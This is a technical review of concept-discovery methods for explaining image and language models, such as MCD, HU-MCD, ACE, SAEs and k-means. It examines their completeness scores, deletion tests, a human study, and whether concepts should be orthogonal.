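Vielhaben and colleagues write that the completeness relation guarantees that concepts relate to the model's reasoning. This claim is too strong, because the contributions have the same sum for any valid split. Suppose we replace C1 with the plane spanned by the first and third axes, and C2 with the second axis. The contributions are now 0.9, 2.0 and 0.25, which again sum to 3.15. The completeness score is still 0.86, because the new concepts span the same three axes. We therefore can't use the sum or the completeness score to justify preferring the original concepts to the new ones.

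A meaningless explanation can even get a perfect score. If the only concept is the direction of w itself, η is 1 and that concept contributes the entire logit, but we learn nothing from it beyond the class score. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with very broad concepts, so they also consider the number of concepts, their dimensions and the angles between them.

η is more informative when compared with chance. On average, a random k-dimensional subspace of a layer with F dimensions contains k/F of the weight vector's squared length. Five concepts with 44 dimensions each cover about 220 of 2,048 dimensions, so random concepts of that size would score about 0.11. MCD's concepts reached 0.5 with about the same number of dimensions. This is good evidence that they cover directions that matter to the classifier, but not that the boundaries between them are in the right places.

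Completeness also doesn't make concepts easy to understand. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people photographs with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to. With MCD's concepts, people were right 31 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing. Participants said they recognised about half of the concepts, but many concepts within a class looked alike.

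Grobrügge and colleagues also tested their successor to MCD, HU-MCD. It keeps MCD's subspaces and completeness relation but clusters whole image segments, which it gets from the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts. People were right 70 per cent of the time with HU-MCD's concepts. The experiment may be somewhat unfair to MCD, because MCD had to return at least five concepts for every class, which could have split some concepts into near-duplicates. Still, the gap is large for two methods that satisfy the same completeness relation.

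### How many concepts should there be?

Spectral clustering requires the number of groups as an input. If the affinity matrix has no links between subspaces, the number of groups equals the number of zero eigenvalues of its Laplacian. Noisy data always produces some false links, so researchers look for the largest gap between successive eigenvalues instead.

This worked poorly for police vans, where the largest gap gave only two concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues used a fixed number of five for most of the 2022 experiments. With five concepts, MCD found one for emergency lights in ResNet50 but not in another classifier, VGG16, which they took as a hint that the two networks use different strategies. But in the appendix they used more concepts for VGG16, and an emergency lights concept appeared there too. The apparent difference was therefore at least partly a result of using only five concepts.

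The 2023 paper mostly adds concepts until η reaches 0.5. This is more principled because it ties the number of concepts to the classifier's weights, but the threshold is still arbitrary. HU-MCD sets the number of concepts to the average number of segments in a photograph of the class. For ten ImageNet classes, the supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* lists from 11 clusters (airliner) to 20 (police van), with completeness scores from 0.65 to 0.79. A class with more visible parts gets more concepts under this rule, whether or not the network distinguishes those parts.

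Until there is a better rule for choosing the number of clusters, it makes sense to run the clustering with several numbers and trust only the conclusions that hold for most of them. This takes little extra compute because the coefficients need to be calculated only once.

### Comparing three networks

Vielhaben and colleagues used MCD to compare three networks: ResNet50, a version of it with an improved training procedure (ResNet50v2), and Swin-T, a vision transformer. They asked for five concepts in each case. These are the completeness scores for the class "beach wagon", along with the networks' accuracy on the ten classes in the study:

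| Network | Accuracy | η with five concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| ResNet50v2 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Swin-T | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The two ResNets have the same architecture, so the difference between them must come from training. On average across the ten classes, 30 concepts in ResNet50v2 covered less of the class weights than three concepts did in ResNet50, even though the 30 had many more dimensions in total. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that ResNet50v2 has a richer feature space.

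That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that the new training procedure put more of the class weights on directions in which activations vary little. PCA drops these directions, so the extra weight on them would lower η without necessarily having much effect on predictions. Comparing the concepts' share of the actual logits would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The study is less clear about which network has the narrowest concepts. It first describes ResNet50's concepts, such as windows, wheels and the car roof, as narrower than those of the other two networks, but its summary describes ResNet50v2's as the narrow ones. The difference in η is therefore better supported than any claim about which network's concepts are narrower.

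### Where the method is exact, and what it costs

The completeness relation is exact only if every operation after the chosen layer is linear, such as averaging or a weighted sum. This condition holds for the last hidden layer of ResNets, Inception networks and Swin transformers. Many other vision transformers base their prediction on one special token instead of an average over positions, so MCD cannot trace the contributions back to positions in the same way.

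Activation maps work in any layer. To compute relevance in earlier layers, Vielhaben and colleagues suggest replacing the rest of the network with a linear approximation, but the contributions would then add up only approximately. In later work on curved concepts, they called the flatness assumption hard to verify and gave each feature vector a degree of membership in every concept instead of assigning it to one cluster.

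The clustering also takes a lot of memory and computation. Pourkamali-Anaraki, Folberth and Becker (2018) explain in *Efficient Solvers for Sparse Subspace Clustering* that the memory standard SSC needs grows with the square of the number of points, and the computation with the cube. The 2022 experiments drew on 128 photographs with 196 positions each, or 25,088 feature vectors before sampling. A full table of coefficients for that many vectors would have about 630 million entries.

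The elastic net algorithm reduces computation by working with a small set of promising points at a time. In tests by You and colleagues, it clustered 7,200 photographs of objects in three minutes, compared with 127 for the original SSC software. With 70,000 handwritten digits, the original ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes, while the new algorithm finished in 28 minutes. MCD is therefore practical for one class at a time. Discovering concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes together would require either far more points or very few from each photograph, and sampling so few could miss rare concepts.

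### Extending MCD to images and text

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders* (Puścian, 2026) adapts MCD to SigLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. SigLIP places images and text in the same space, so a photograph and a matching caption should have similar vectors. The two encoders don't interact while they process their inputs, so Puścian finds concepts in each separately and then compares the two sets.

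The experiments use photographs and captions from a dataset with boxes drawn around people, animals, vehicles, clothing and other things. Puścian clusters 5,000 image patches into six concepts and trains a linear classifier to predict which patches lie inside a box. To test whether images and text share concepts, he correlates the activation of image concepts with that of text concepts across matching pairs:

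| Type of thing | Correlation between image and text concepts |
|---|---|
| Clothing | +0.86 |
| People | +0.36 |
| Other | +0.27 |
| Animals | −0.24 |
| Scene | −0.35 |
| Vehicles | −0.47 |

Only the clothing concepts matched well between images and text. Puścian suggests that the image concepts for vehicles follow shape and texture while the text concepts follow meaning. The poor matches may also arise because SigLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, although Puścian reduced this separation by removing the two strongest directions before the comparison.

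Some results were encouraging. One concept outlined dogs' bodies but left out the coat one of them was wearing. Other results were harder to interpret. In a photograph of a cyclist, the concept that contributed most to "vehicle" covered the rider and not the bicycle. For an excavator, two concepts contributed +132 and +129 and two others contributed −89 and −75, but none of them clearly marked the vehicle. We would expect an unstable split to produce large contributions that mostly cancel, although they could also reflect how the classifier works.

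Puścian wrongly states that MCD assumes orthogonal concepts, and calculates each contribution by projecting the vector onto one concept at a time. In the four-channel example, this would give 2.5, 1.84 and 0.25, which add up to 4.59 instead of 3.15. Sparse subspace clustering doesn't produce orthogonal concepts, so the formula needs either an extra step that makes them orthogonal or MCD's joint split. The contributions explain only the added classifier, not SigLIP itself, so a concept that contributes to the "vehicle" classification may have played no part in how SigLIP matches photographs with captions.

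## How do the methods compare when tested side by side?

In their 2023 paper on MCD, Vielhaben and colleagues tested five discovery methods on the same network. They classify the methods by whether a concept can have several dimensions and whether concepts can be oblique:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Several dimensions? | Oblique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD-SSC | Sparse subspace clustering, then PCA on each cluster | Yes | Yes |
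| MCD-SSC-ortho | Turns MCD-SSC's subspaces until they meet at right angles | Yes | No |
| MCD-kmeans | k-means, then PCA on each cluster | Yes | Yes |
| ICE/MCD-PCA | PCA on all the feature vectors | No | No |
| ACE | k-means on image segments, then a CAV for each group | No | Yes |

MCD-SSC is the standard form of MCD. The table covers only methods that discover concepts, so it leaves out TCAV. By definition, TCAV would belong beside ACE, because both represent each concept as a single direction that can lie at any angle. The NMF form of ICE would also belong there.

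To find out whether a property matters, we need to compare two methods that differ only in that property. MCD-SSC and MCD-SSC-ortho nearly meet this condition, because they reach the same completeness score with the same number of concepts and dimensions, and differ mainly in the angles between their concepts.

No two of the methods differ only in how many dimensions they use for each concept. ACE and MCD-SSC differ in this, but also in what they cluster, how they cluster it and how they rank the results. Comparing MCD-SSC with a version that kept only the leading direction of each cluster would have isolated the effect of the number of dimensions.

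### Deleting concepts in ten classes

The test used ResNet50v2 and ten ImageNet classes: airliner, beach wagon, hummingbird, Siamese cat, ox, golden retriever, tailed frog, zebra, container ship and police van. For the four MCD variants, Vielhaben and colleagues added concepts until the concepts covered half of the class's squared weight vector (η = 0.5). ACE has no comparable coverage score, so the researchers kept its usual 25 groups.

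They then ran the concept deletion test, which removes concepts in order of importance and measures how fast accuracy falls. For the MCD variants, they assigned each part of a photograph to the concept with the strongest activation there. They never removed parts where the orthogonal complement was strongest.

With the two orthogonal methods, accuracy fell after the first deletion and then levelled off, so each had found only one relevant concept. Vielhaben and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that concepts be at right angles to each other. Among the other three methods, accuracy fell fastest for MCD-SSC, so they conclude that its concepts are the most faithful.

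A photograph of a golden retriever illustrates the pattern in the curves. MCD-SSC separated the head from the rest of the fur, and four of its five concepts contributed notably to the class score. The orthogonal methods put the head and fur in one concept, which supplied almost the entire score.

The comparison between MCD-SSC and its orthogonal version is the most informative, because the two differ in little besides orthogonality. The comparison with MCD-kmeans is weaker, since the MCD-kmeans curve can include at most two deletions. To average over classes, Vielhaben and colleagues deleted only as many concepts as the class with the fewest had. MCD-kmeans averaged 2.7 concepts per class, so at least one class had two or fewer.

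The comparison with ACE is even weaker because the methods ranked their concepts differently. The MCD variants ranked concepts separately for each photograph, by how much each contributed to that photograph's class score, while ACE used TCAV scores to produce one ranking for the whole class.

Suppose a network recognises half of its police vans by their livery and the other half by their lights. A method that ranks concepts separately for each photograph always deletes the decisive one first, so accuracy drops to zero after one deletion. A method that uses one ranking for all photographs deletes the livery first from every photograph, so accuracy drops only to 50 per cent. The accuracy curves differ even though both methods found the same two concepts.

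ACE's ranking may also have been unusually coarse. Nicolson and colleagues pointed out that the TCAV score of a single CAV in the last hidden layer can only be 0 or 1. If ACE used that layer, as the other methods did, several of its concepts may have had the same average score, which would make their order arbitrary.

MCD can also rank concepts for a whole class, by the length of each concept's part of the weight vector, and using that ranking would have made the comparison with ACE fairer. As it was run, the deletion test gives fairly good evidence that oblique concepts suit this network better than orthogonal ones, but little evidence that MCD's concepts are more faithful than ACE's.

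### Fewer concepts, more dimensions

Vielhaben and colleagues also argue that MCD gives more concise explanations, because it needs far fewer concepts to reach η = 0.5. The first two columns of numbers below are their averages over the ten classes. The third multiplies the two averages, and the last is the completeness score we would expect from a random subspace of that size in a layer with 2,048 dimensions:

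| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions | Expected η for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD-SSC | 4.8 | 44.2 | about 212 | 0.10 |
| MCD-SSC-ortho | 4.8 | 44.2 | about 212 | 0.10 |
| MCD-kmeans | 2.7 | 74.7 | about 202 | 0.10 |
| ICE/MCD-PCA | 146.7 | 1 | about 147 | 0.07 |

The totals are approximate, because classes with more concepts may have smaller ones. To cover the same share of the weight vector, PCA needs about 30 times as many concepts as MCD-SSC but roughly 30 per cent fewer dimensions in total. All four methods do much better than random subspaces, PCA by the widest margin.

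So the number of concepts isn't a good measure of how compactly a method describes the network. We could sort PCA's 147 directions into five arbitrary bundles and call each one a concept. We would then have about as many concepts as MCD-SSC, the same completeness score and fewer dimensions, but no reason to expect any bundle to mean anything.

An explanation with five concept heatmaps is much easier to study than one with 147, provided that each heatmap shows one coherent thing. The case for MCD therefore depends on whether its groups are coherent, which neither the number of concepts nor the completeness score measures.

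MCD-kmeans scores best on the number of concepts, with 2.7, but these may be too broad to be informative. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between concepts and examined how the concepts appeared in photographs.

### How far apart are the concepts?

The distance between two subspaces depends on their principal angles θ₁, …, θₘ, where m is the number of dimensions of the smaller subspace:

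Δ = √((θ₁² + … + θₘ²) / m)

This distance is a kind of average angle, ranging from 0 degrees for identical subspaces to 90 degrees for orthogonal ones. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees, so their distance is √((0² + 90²) / 2), or about 64 degrees.

Vielhaben and colleagues measured the average angular distance between concepts of the same class. It was 68 degrees (1.19 radians) for MCD-SSC, 48 degrees (0.83 radians) for MCD-kmeans, and 90 degrees by construction for the two orthogonal methods.

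Both oblique methods found concepts that are much closer together than random subspaces would be, as we would expect if the parts of an animal or vehicle share many features. Two random 44-dimensional subspaces of this layer would be about 83 degrees apart, and two random 75-dimensional ones about 81 degrees. The concepts from MCD-SSC were further apart than those from MCD-kmeans.

However, the average can be large even when two concepts almost share a direction. If one of 44 principal angles is 1 degree and the other 43 are 69 degrees, the distance is still 68 degrees, but MCD may give the two concepts large contributions of opposite sign. The smallest principal angle would reveal this problem better than the average.

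A visual check gave results consistent with the distances. Vielhaben and colleagues looked at typical photographs for the basketball, golden retriever and airliner classes. They described the MCD-kmeans concepts as very broad and hard to tell apart, and the MCD-SSC and ACE concepts as medium broad. With the orthogonal methods, one concept was broad and the rest were barely active. These are the impressions of MCD's own designers on three classes, and they did not ask anyone else whether MCD's concepts were recognisable.

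### Replacing grid positions with segments

In their work on HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues suspected that MCD's concepts are hard to understand because MCD clusters single positions in a coarse grid, which produces blocky regions that ignore the edges of objects. HU-MCD therefore clusters whole segments, as ACE does.

The method starts with 400 photographs of a class, divides each one at the Segment Anything Model's finest level, and ignores segments that cover less than 1 per cent of the photograph. The network then has to process each segment separately. ACE does this by enlarging the segment and filling the area around it with grey, which causes problems.

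HU-MCD avoids both by using masked convolutions, a technique that Balasubramanian and Feizi published in 2023. A convolutional layer computes each activation from a small window of the previous layer. The photograph passes through the network with a mask that marks the segment, and each layer discards the activations that depend only on pixels outside it. The segment keeps its size and shape, and no grey pixels enter the network.

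When a window straddles the edge of a segment, Balasubramanian and Feizi fill the strip outside the edge with an average of nearby pixels inside it. Grobrügge and colleagues found this unsuitable for tightly outlined segments, because it could turn a car tyre into a uniform patch with no visible shape. They instead apply the first layer to the original photograph and start masking after it. In ResNet50, whose first layer uses windows of 7 × 7 pixels, this includes information from only a narrow strip around the segment.

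That strip causes a different problem for backgrounds, because the area around a zebra has a zebra-shaped hole, and a strip inside the hole could reveal the animal. HU-MCD therefore shrinks any segment that covers more than a quarter of the photograph. The remaining steps are the same as in MCD.

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with MCD and ACE on the same ten classes, using 50 new photographs of each. In the deletion test, accuracy fell fastest for HU-MCD. In the insertion test, which starts from a fully masked photograph, ACE did little better than adding concepts in random order. HU-MCD did at least as well as MCD throughout this test, but the gap between them was smaller than in the deletion test.

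These results have some of the same weaknesses as the earlier comparison. ACE again used a single ranking for each class. The tests also included only concepts that appeared in at least 75 per cent of the photographs, so they did not test rare concepts, such as an unusual background that misleads the network in a few cases.

Grobrügge and colleagues also tested HU-MCD with grey filling instead of masked convolutions, once with segments at their original size and once with enlarged segments, as in ACE. Both versions still represented concepts as subspaces but did worse than the version with masked convolutions, so at least part of HU-MCD's advantage comes from how the network processes a segment.

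Grobrügge and colleagues conclude from the experiment that distorting a segment's scale and proportions harms the explanation. But the grey version that kept the original scale did about as badly as the one that didn't, so the grey filling seems to be the main cause of the poor results. This supports the complaint about grey filling in ACE more than the complaint about enlargement.

### What 41 people recognised

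In the human study, participants matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts, each represented by ten typical examples. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

Grobrügge and colleagues recruited the participants online and paid them a small bonus for each right answer. Each of the 41 people whose answers they analysed saw five classes, with one question per method for each class:

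| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts that people recognised | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Concepts recognised and given a description of their own | 61% | 38% | 38% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts in a class | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

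The matching scores correspond to 144 right answers for HU-MCD, 88 for ACE and 64 for MCD, each out of 205. HU-MCD's lead over the other two is far too large to be due to chance. ACE's lead over MCD is less certain, because its p-value of 0.029 would not pass a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons.

The descriptions support the view that MCD's concepts for a class looked too much alike. Grobrügge and colleagues turned the descriptions into word vectors and measured their similarity. For MCD, different people's descriptions of the same concept were barely more similar (0.41) than descriptions of different concepts (0.38).

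Grobrügge and colleagues give 20 per cent as the score for random guessing because there were five options, but participants could select up to three concepts, or none. If an answer counted as right whenever it included the correct concept, someone who always picked three at random would be right 60 per cent of the time. The researchers don't explain how they scored multiple selections, so we don't know how far MCD's 31 per cent is from chance.

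The same uncertainty affects the gaps between the methods. Participants who can't tell concepts apart may select several, which could raise the score for a confusing method, or none, which would lower it. Grobrügge and colleagues also excluded participants who scored below 20 per cent. This probably raised all three scores but is unlikely to explain the 39-point gap between HU-MCD and MCD.

The requirement that MCD return at least five concepts per class may have mattered more. If a class had exactly five concepts, participants had to choose among all of them, even if they were similar. HU-MCD found more clusters, and the study drew five at random from its ten most important concepts.

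### Segments or subspaces?

Segments are a more likely reason for HU-MCD's success than its multi-dimensional subspaces, which ACE doesn't use. MCD also uses subspaces, but it had the lowest matching score, at 31 per cent. Replacing its grid positions with segments while keeping the subspaces raised the score to 70 per cent.

Segments from the Segment Anything Model probably help because people drew or corrected many of the outlines it learned from, so it tends to divide a photograph in ways that make sense to people. An outlined beak is also easier to recognise than a blurred block that covers part of a beak and part of the sky. Some of HU-MCD's advantage may come from this clearer display rather than from better concepts.

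Segments also restrict in advance what a concept can look like in HU-MCD, which is part of why its explanations are easier to understand. A colour or texture that extends over several objects has no outline of its own, so it can become a concept only if it dominates whole segments. The objection to ACE's segments applies here too, because the Segment Anything Model draws its outlines without using the network under study.

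Researchers could separate the two influences by giving HU-MCD's segments to a method that represents each concept as a single direction. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this. It lists visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", then uses a text-prompted version of the Segment Anything Model to find them in photographs. It drops attributes that it rarely finds and processes the remaining segments with masked convolutions.

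It then represents each attribute by a single CAV, which is the average activation of the segments that show that attribute minus the average activation of segments that show other attributes. It therefore compares segments with other segments, while ACE compares them with whole photographs.

Elisha and colleagues report that *ConEx* outperformed earlier concept-based methods in tests of faithfulness, concept quality and how well people understood the explanations. This suggests that a method with good segments can do well without subspaces. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subspaces, because *ConEx* also takes its concepts from a list of words. The list makes concepts easy to name but limits the method to concepts on it. We still lack an experiment that changes only the number of dimensions.

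### Labelled and unlabelled directions in transformers

All the comparisons so far come from image classifiers, and most of them from a single convolutional network. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of concept vector in transformers, using both images and text. It shows how much worse concepts perform when they are discovered instead of learned from labels. It doesn't test the two properties, because each concept was a single direction and none of the methods required the directions to be at right angles.

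Two of the five methods use labels. One takes the average activation of all the positive examples, and the other trains a linear classifier and uses its normal, as TCAV does. The other three work without labels:

- *k-means centroids* are the centres of the clusters.
- *Cluster-based classifiers* learn to separate one k-means cluster from the others, and their normals serve as the concept vectors. This resembles the way ACE gets its CAVs.
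- *SAE directions* come from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained.

The task was to detect whether an image or text contained a labelled concept, such as a dog, leather, or an expression of joy. A transformer has one activation per token, so Goldberg and colleagues measured how closely each token's activation aligned with the concept vector and took the highest value. If it exceeded a threshold, they counted the concept as present.

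They measured success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged photographs that contain the concept) and recall (the share of photographs containing the concept that are flagged). For example, if 120 photographs contain a dog and the detector flags 100 photographs, 80 of them correctly, its precision is 80 per cent, its recall is 67 per cent and its F1 score is 0.73.

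In the table, COCO and Pascal contain everyday photographs and OpenSurfaces contains photographs with labelled materials. PERSUADE consists of school essays, El Capitan of software reviews and GoEmotions of Reddit comments. The image scores come from the model CLIP. The text scores come from Llama, except those for SAEs, which come from Gemma:

| Dataset | Average of labelled examples | Classifier trained on labels | k-means centroids | Cluster-based classifiers | SAE directions |
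|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Pascal | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| PERSUADE | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| El Capitan | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GoEmotions | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Classifiers trained on labels did best on almost every dataset, but k-means was often close behind. On Pascal, its centroids scored 0.79 and the classifiers scored 0.82. Much of what people label in these images and texts therefore corresponds to clusters in the activations.

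These scores overstate how useful the methods that work without labels would be for exploring an unfamiliar model. K-means produced 1,000 clusters of tokens, and Goldberg and colleagues used labelled data to find the one that best detected each concept. A researcher without labels would have to inspect the clusters to find the right one, and the scores don't measure whether they would succeed.

K-means centroids and cluster-based classifiers had very similar scores, even though using a cluster's centre instead of its CAV can reverse a TCAV score. One likely reason is that Goldberg and colleagues first subtracted the average activation, which removes much of what all inputs have in common. They also tested detection, whereas a TCAV score measures a concept's effect on a class. The choice between the two vectors seems to matter little for detection with centred activations.

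All five methods scored poorly on materials, between 0.48 and 0.56. *ConceptScope* (2025), which uses an SAE to look for biases in image collections, also reports lower scores on a texture dataset than on more general ones. But on a set of simple artificial shapes, the four methods other than SAEs all scored at least 0.97 with CLIP, so these images are too easy to show which method is better.

### Do sparse autoencoders really do worse?

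SAEs have the lowest score in most rows of the table, but the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. Goldberg and colleagues could choose the best layer for each concept when testing the other methods. Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so they used publicly available ones. For images, they used an SAE from a single late layer of CLIP. For text, they had to use a different language model.

The result also depends on how they combined the tokens. When they averaged over all tokens instead of taking the highest value, the order of k-means and SAEs was reversed on the image datasets:

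| Dataset | k-means, highest token | SAE, highest token | k-means, average | SAE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Pascal | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

SAEs perform equally well whether or not only the highest-scoring token is used, while k-means performs much better with only that token. Goldberg and colleagues explain that using only the highest-scoring token usually helps because transformers concentrate the reliable evidence for a concept in a few tokens. Most of the other tokens that people labelled as part of the concept are hard to distinguish from the background. Even in the best layers, only about 40 per cent of the labelled tokens in OpenSurfaces stood out from nearly all the background tokens.

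They prove that attention, which lets tokens exchange information, can widen the gaps between tokens in which a concept is already strongly active. SAEs may benefit less from picking out these tokens because their sparsity penalty already suppresses weak activations and shrinks strong ones. K-means is still ahead when each method uses its best rule, though the difference in layers remains.

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It trained the SAE without labels, then tested how well a simple classifier could recognise each labelled concept from the activation of a single direction. Even a basic SAE did better than k-means and PCA, although all three were about equally good at rebuilding the activations. The k-means cluster that best matched "person" responded to roads, and PCA's "person" direction often covered only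 part of the body.

The study on scientific discovery trained several SAEs for the task and kept the one that best matched the labelled concepts on the training data, while Goldberg and colleagues used existing SAEs. An SAE chosen this way may therefore beat k-means even if an existing one does not. Neither study supports a general ranking of SAEs and k-means.

Both studies also measure agreement with human labels, not faithfulness. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) comes closer to testing whether language models use the concepts. It compares its own method, VQLC, which needs less memory, with k-means and an older clustering method, LACOAT. It runs a deletion test on the activations. For each concept direction v of length one, it replaces the activation x with x − (x · v)v, which removes everything along that direction, and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes.

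On a set of news articles, removing a concept direction changed the answer by 0.718 to 0.726 in RoBERTa, 0.195 to 0.203 in Qwen and 0.010 to 0.028 in Llama, depending on which of the three methods had found the direction. The choice of model made far more difference than the choice of method. The effect may have been so small in Llama because the model stores the same information in other directions too. A method that looks faithful in one network may look almost irrelevant in another, which is a reason for caution about the tests on ResNet50v2.

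## Should concepts be orthogonal?

Suppose a layer has two channels and two concepts, c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length one, and they are 53 degrees apart. We want to know how much of each concept the activation x = (2, 0.8) contains.

Only c₂ is nonzero in the second channel, so x must contain one unit of c₂, which contributes (0.6, 0.8). The remaining (1.4, 0) is 1.4 units of c₁. The oblique coordinates of x are therefore 1.4 and 1.

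A common shortcut is to project x onto each concept separately, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives 2 for c₁ and 1.84 for c₂. Both are too high, because each concept points partly along the other. The 2 consists of 1.4 from the 1.4 units of c₁ plus 0.6 from the one unit of c₂, and the 1.84 consists of 1 from c₂ plus 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84 from c₁. Adding up the concepts in these amounts gives (3.10, 1.47) instead of (2, 0.8). For orthogonal concepts, the projections and the coordinates are the same.

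### One direction to add a concept, another to read it

We can still read oblique coordinates by multiplication, but we need a second set of directions, called the dual basis. Each dual direction is at right angles to every concept except its own, and its product with its own concept is 1. In the example, the dual directions are d₁ = (1, −0.75) and d₂ = (0, 1.25). Multiplying x by d₁ gives 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, and multiplying it by d₂ gives 1.

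An oblique concept therefore has one direction for adding it to an activation and another for measuring how much of it is present. Pattern-based CAVs estimate the first, while the normal of a linear classifier is closer to the second. In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, the dual direction for stripes is a multiple of (1, −1), and the classifier's normal points the same way.

However, dual directions amplify noise. For two concepts at an angle θ, each dual direction has length 1/sin θ, which is 1.25 in the example. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects every channel, the measured amount of c₁ has a standard deviation of 0.125. The noise is multiplied by 2 at 30 degrees and by about 5.8 at 10 degrees.

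With more than two concepts, how much reading one concept amplifies noise depends on the angle between its direction and the span of all the others. This angle can be much smaller than the angle between any two concepts. For example, the direction (0.7, 0.7, 0.14) is about 46 degrees from both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), but only 8 degrees from the plane they span, so reading that concept amplifies noise by a factor of 7.

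### What orthogonality simplifies

Importance is easier to divide among concepts if they are orthogonal. When MCD ranks concepts that aren't orthogonal for a whole class, the squared lengths of their parts of the weight vector don't add up to the squared length of the whole vector. The difference is made up of cross terms that each belong to two concepts, so no concept has a definite share of the total. With orthogonal concepts, the cross terms are zero.

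Vielhaben and colleagues suggest using principal angles to bound the size of the cross terms from above and below. The upper bound is correct, but the lower bound fails for two nearly identical planes. Their principal angles are close to zero, yet a vector in one plane can be perpendicular to a vector in the other, which makes the cross term zero.

Edits are also simpler when concepts are orthogonal. To remove a concept, researchers often subtract the activation's projection onto the concept's direction, as in the deletion test on RoBERTa, Qwen and Llama. Doing this for c₁ changes x to (0, 0.8), which is one unit of c₂ and minus 0.6 units of c₁, so the edit removes too much of c₁. Subtracting the oblique coordinate, 1.4 units, leaves exactly one unit of c₂.

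But we can calculate the 1.4 only if we know about c₂. If we didn't, our best estimate for c₁ would be 2. Discovering a new oblique concept can therefore change the measured amounts of all the existing ones, while discovering a new orthogonal concept does not. This is an advantage of orthogonality, since no discovery method can guarantee a complete list of concepts.

### The argument from independent concepts

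Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) argue in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* that orthogonality is a property of interpretable concepts, not just a convenience. Their method rotates the axes of a layer until only a few concept detectors respond at each position in an image. A patch may be both "car" and "red", for instance, but it shouldn't also be "plane" and "white". Each detector is a linear classifier with its own direction, and the method forces these directions to be orthogonal.

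One argument for making concept detectors orthogonal is that some concepts, such as being a car and being red, are independent. If the angle between the car and red detectors is below 90 degrees, some patches will count as red just because they show a car.

This argument leaves out the difference between the directions a network adds to encode concepts (c₁ and c₂) and the directions used to read them (d₁ and d₂). A patch that contains only c₁ scores zero on d₂, although c₁ and c₂ are 53 degrees apart and d₁ and d₂ are 127 degrees apart. For cars not to affect the score for "red", the detector for "red" has to be at right angles to the direction that the network uses to encode cars, but it can be at any angle to the detector for "car".

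Doumanoglou and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't cover positively correlated concepts, such as a car and its door. They also consider mutually exclusive concepts, such as "car" and "tree", whose directions we might expect to be more than 90 degrees apart. Three directions can all be 120 degrees from one another, but for 64 directions the limit is 90.9 degrees, so orthogonality is a good approximation for large sets of mutually exclusive concepts.

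As a check, they trained detectors for 660 labelled objects and parts, without requiring orthogonality, in two networks with 512 channels in the layer under study:

| Network | Average angle | Standard deviation | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 85.7° | 3.8° | 45.5° |
| VGG16 | 88.2° | 2.8° | 57.7° |
| Random directions (expected) | 90° | 2.5° | about 79° |

They take the averages as support for orthogonality, but the averages are weak evidence that networks arrange concepts at right angles, because random directions in a 512-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal, as the last row shows. The smallest angles are more informative, because they are far below what chance would produce among 217,470 pairs. Most pairs are nearly orthogonal, but a few overlap heavily, as we would expect if related concepts share features. This evidence is indirect, since the angles are between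 reading directions.

### Related concepts and limited room

Those few pairs are the main reason to allow non-orthogonal concepts. When two concepts share a feature, as a dog's head and body share fur, a method that requires orthogonality has to assign that feature to one of them or split it in a way the network may not.

Orthogonality also limits the number of concepts, so the 660 detectors could not all have been orthogonal in a layer with 512 channels. Exact oblique coordinates have the same limit, which weakens the objection to orthogonality. They require a dual basis, which exists only if no concept is a mixture of the others, and that is impossible for 660 directions in 512 dimensions.

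A network can exceed the limit only if some concepts interfere with each other, but the interference stays small if few are active at once. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04. If 20 other concepts are active at equal strength, together they typically shift the projection onto one concept's direction by about 0.2 times that strength.

### Angles depend on the coordinates

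The angle between two concepts also depends on how the activations are centred and spread. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) explains that all concepts seem to point the same way if the activations are far from zero. Suppose the average activation is (10, 11) for pictures of cats and (11, 10) for pictures of cars. These vectors are only about 5 degrees apart, but they point in opposite directions if we first subtract their midpoint, (10.5, 10.5). Angles can still mislead after centring if the activations form a long, thin cloud, because unrelated concepts at the same end of the cloud are separated by a small angle.

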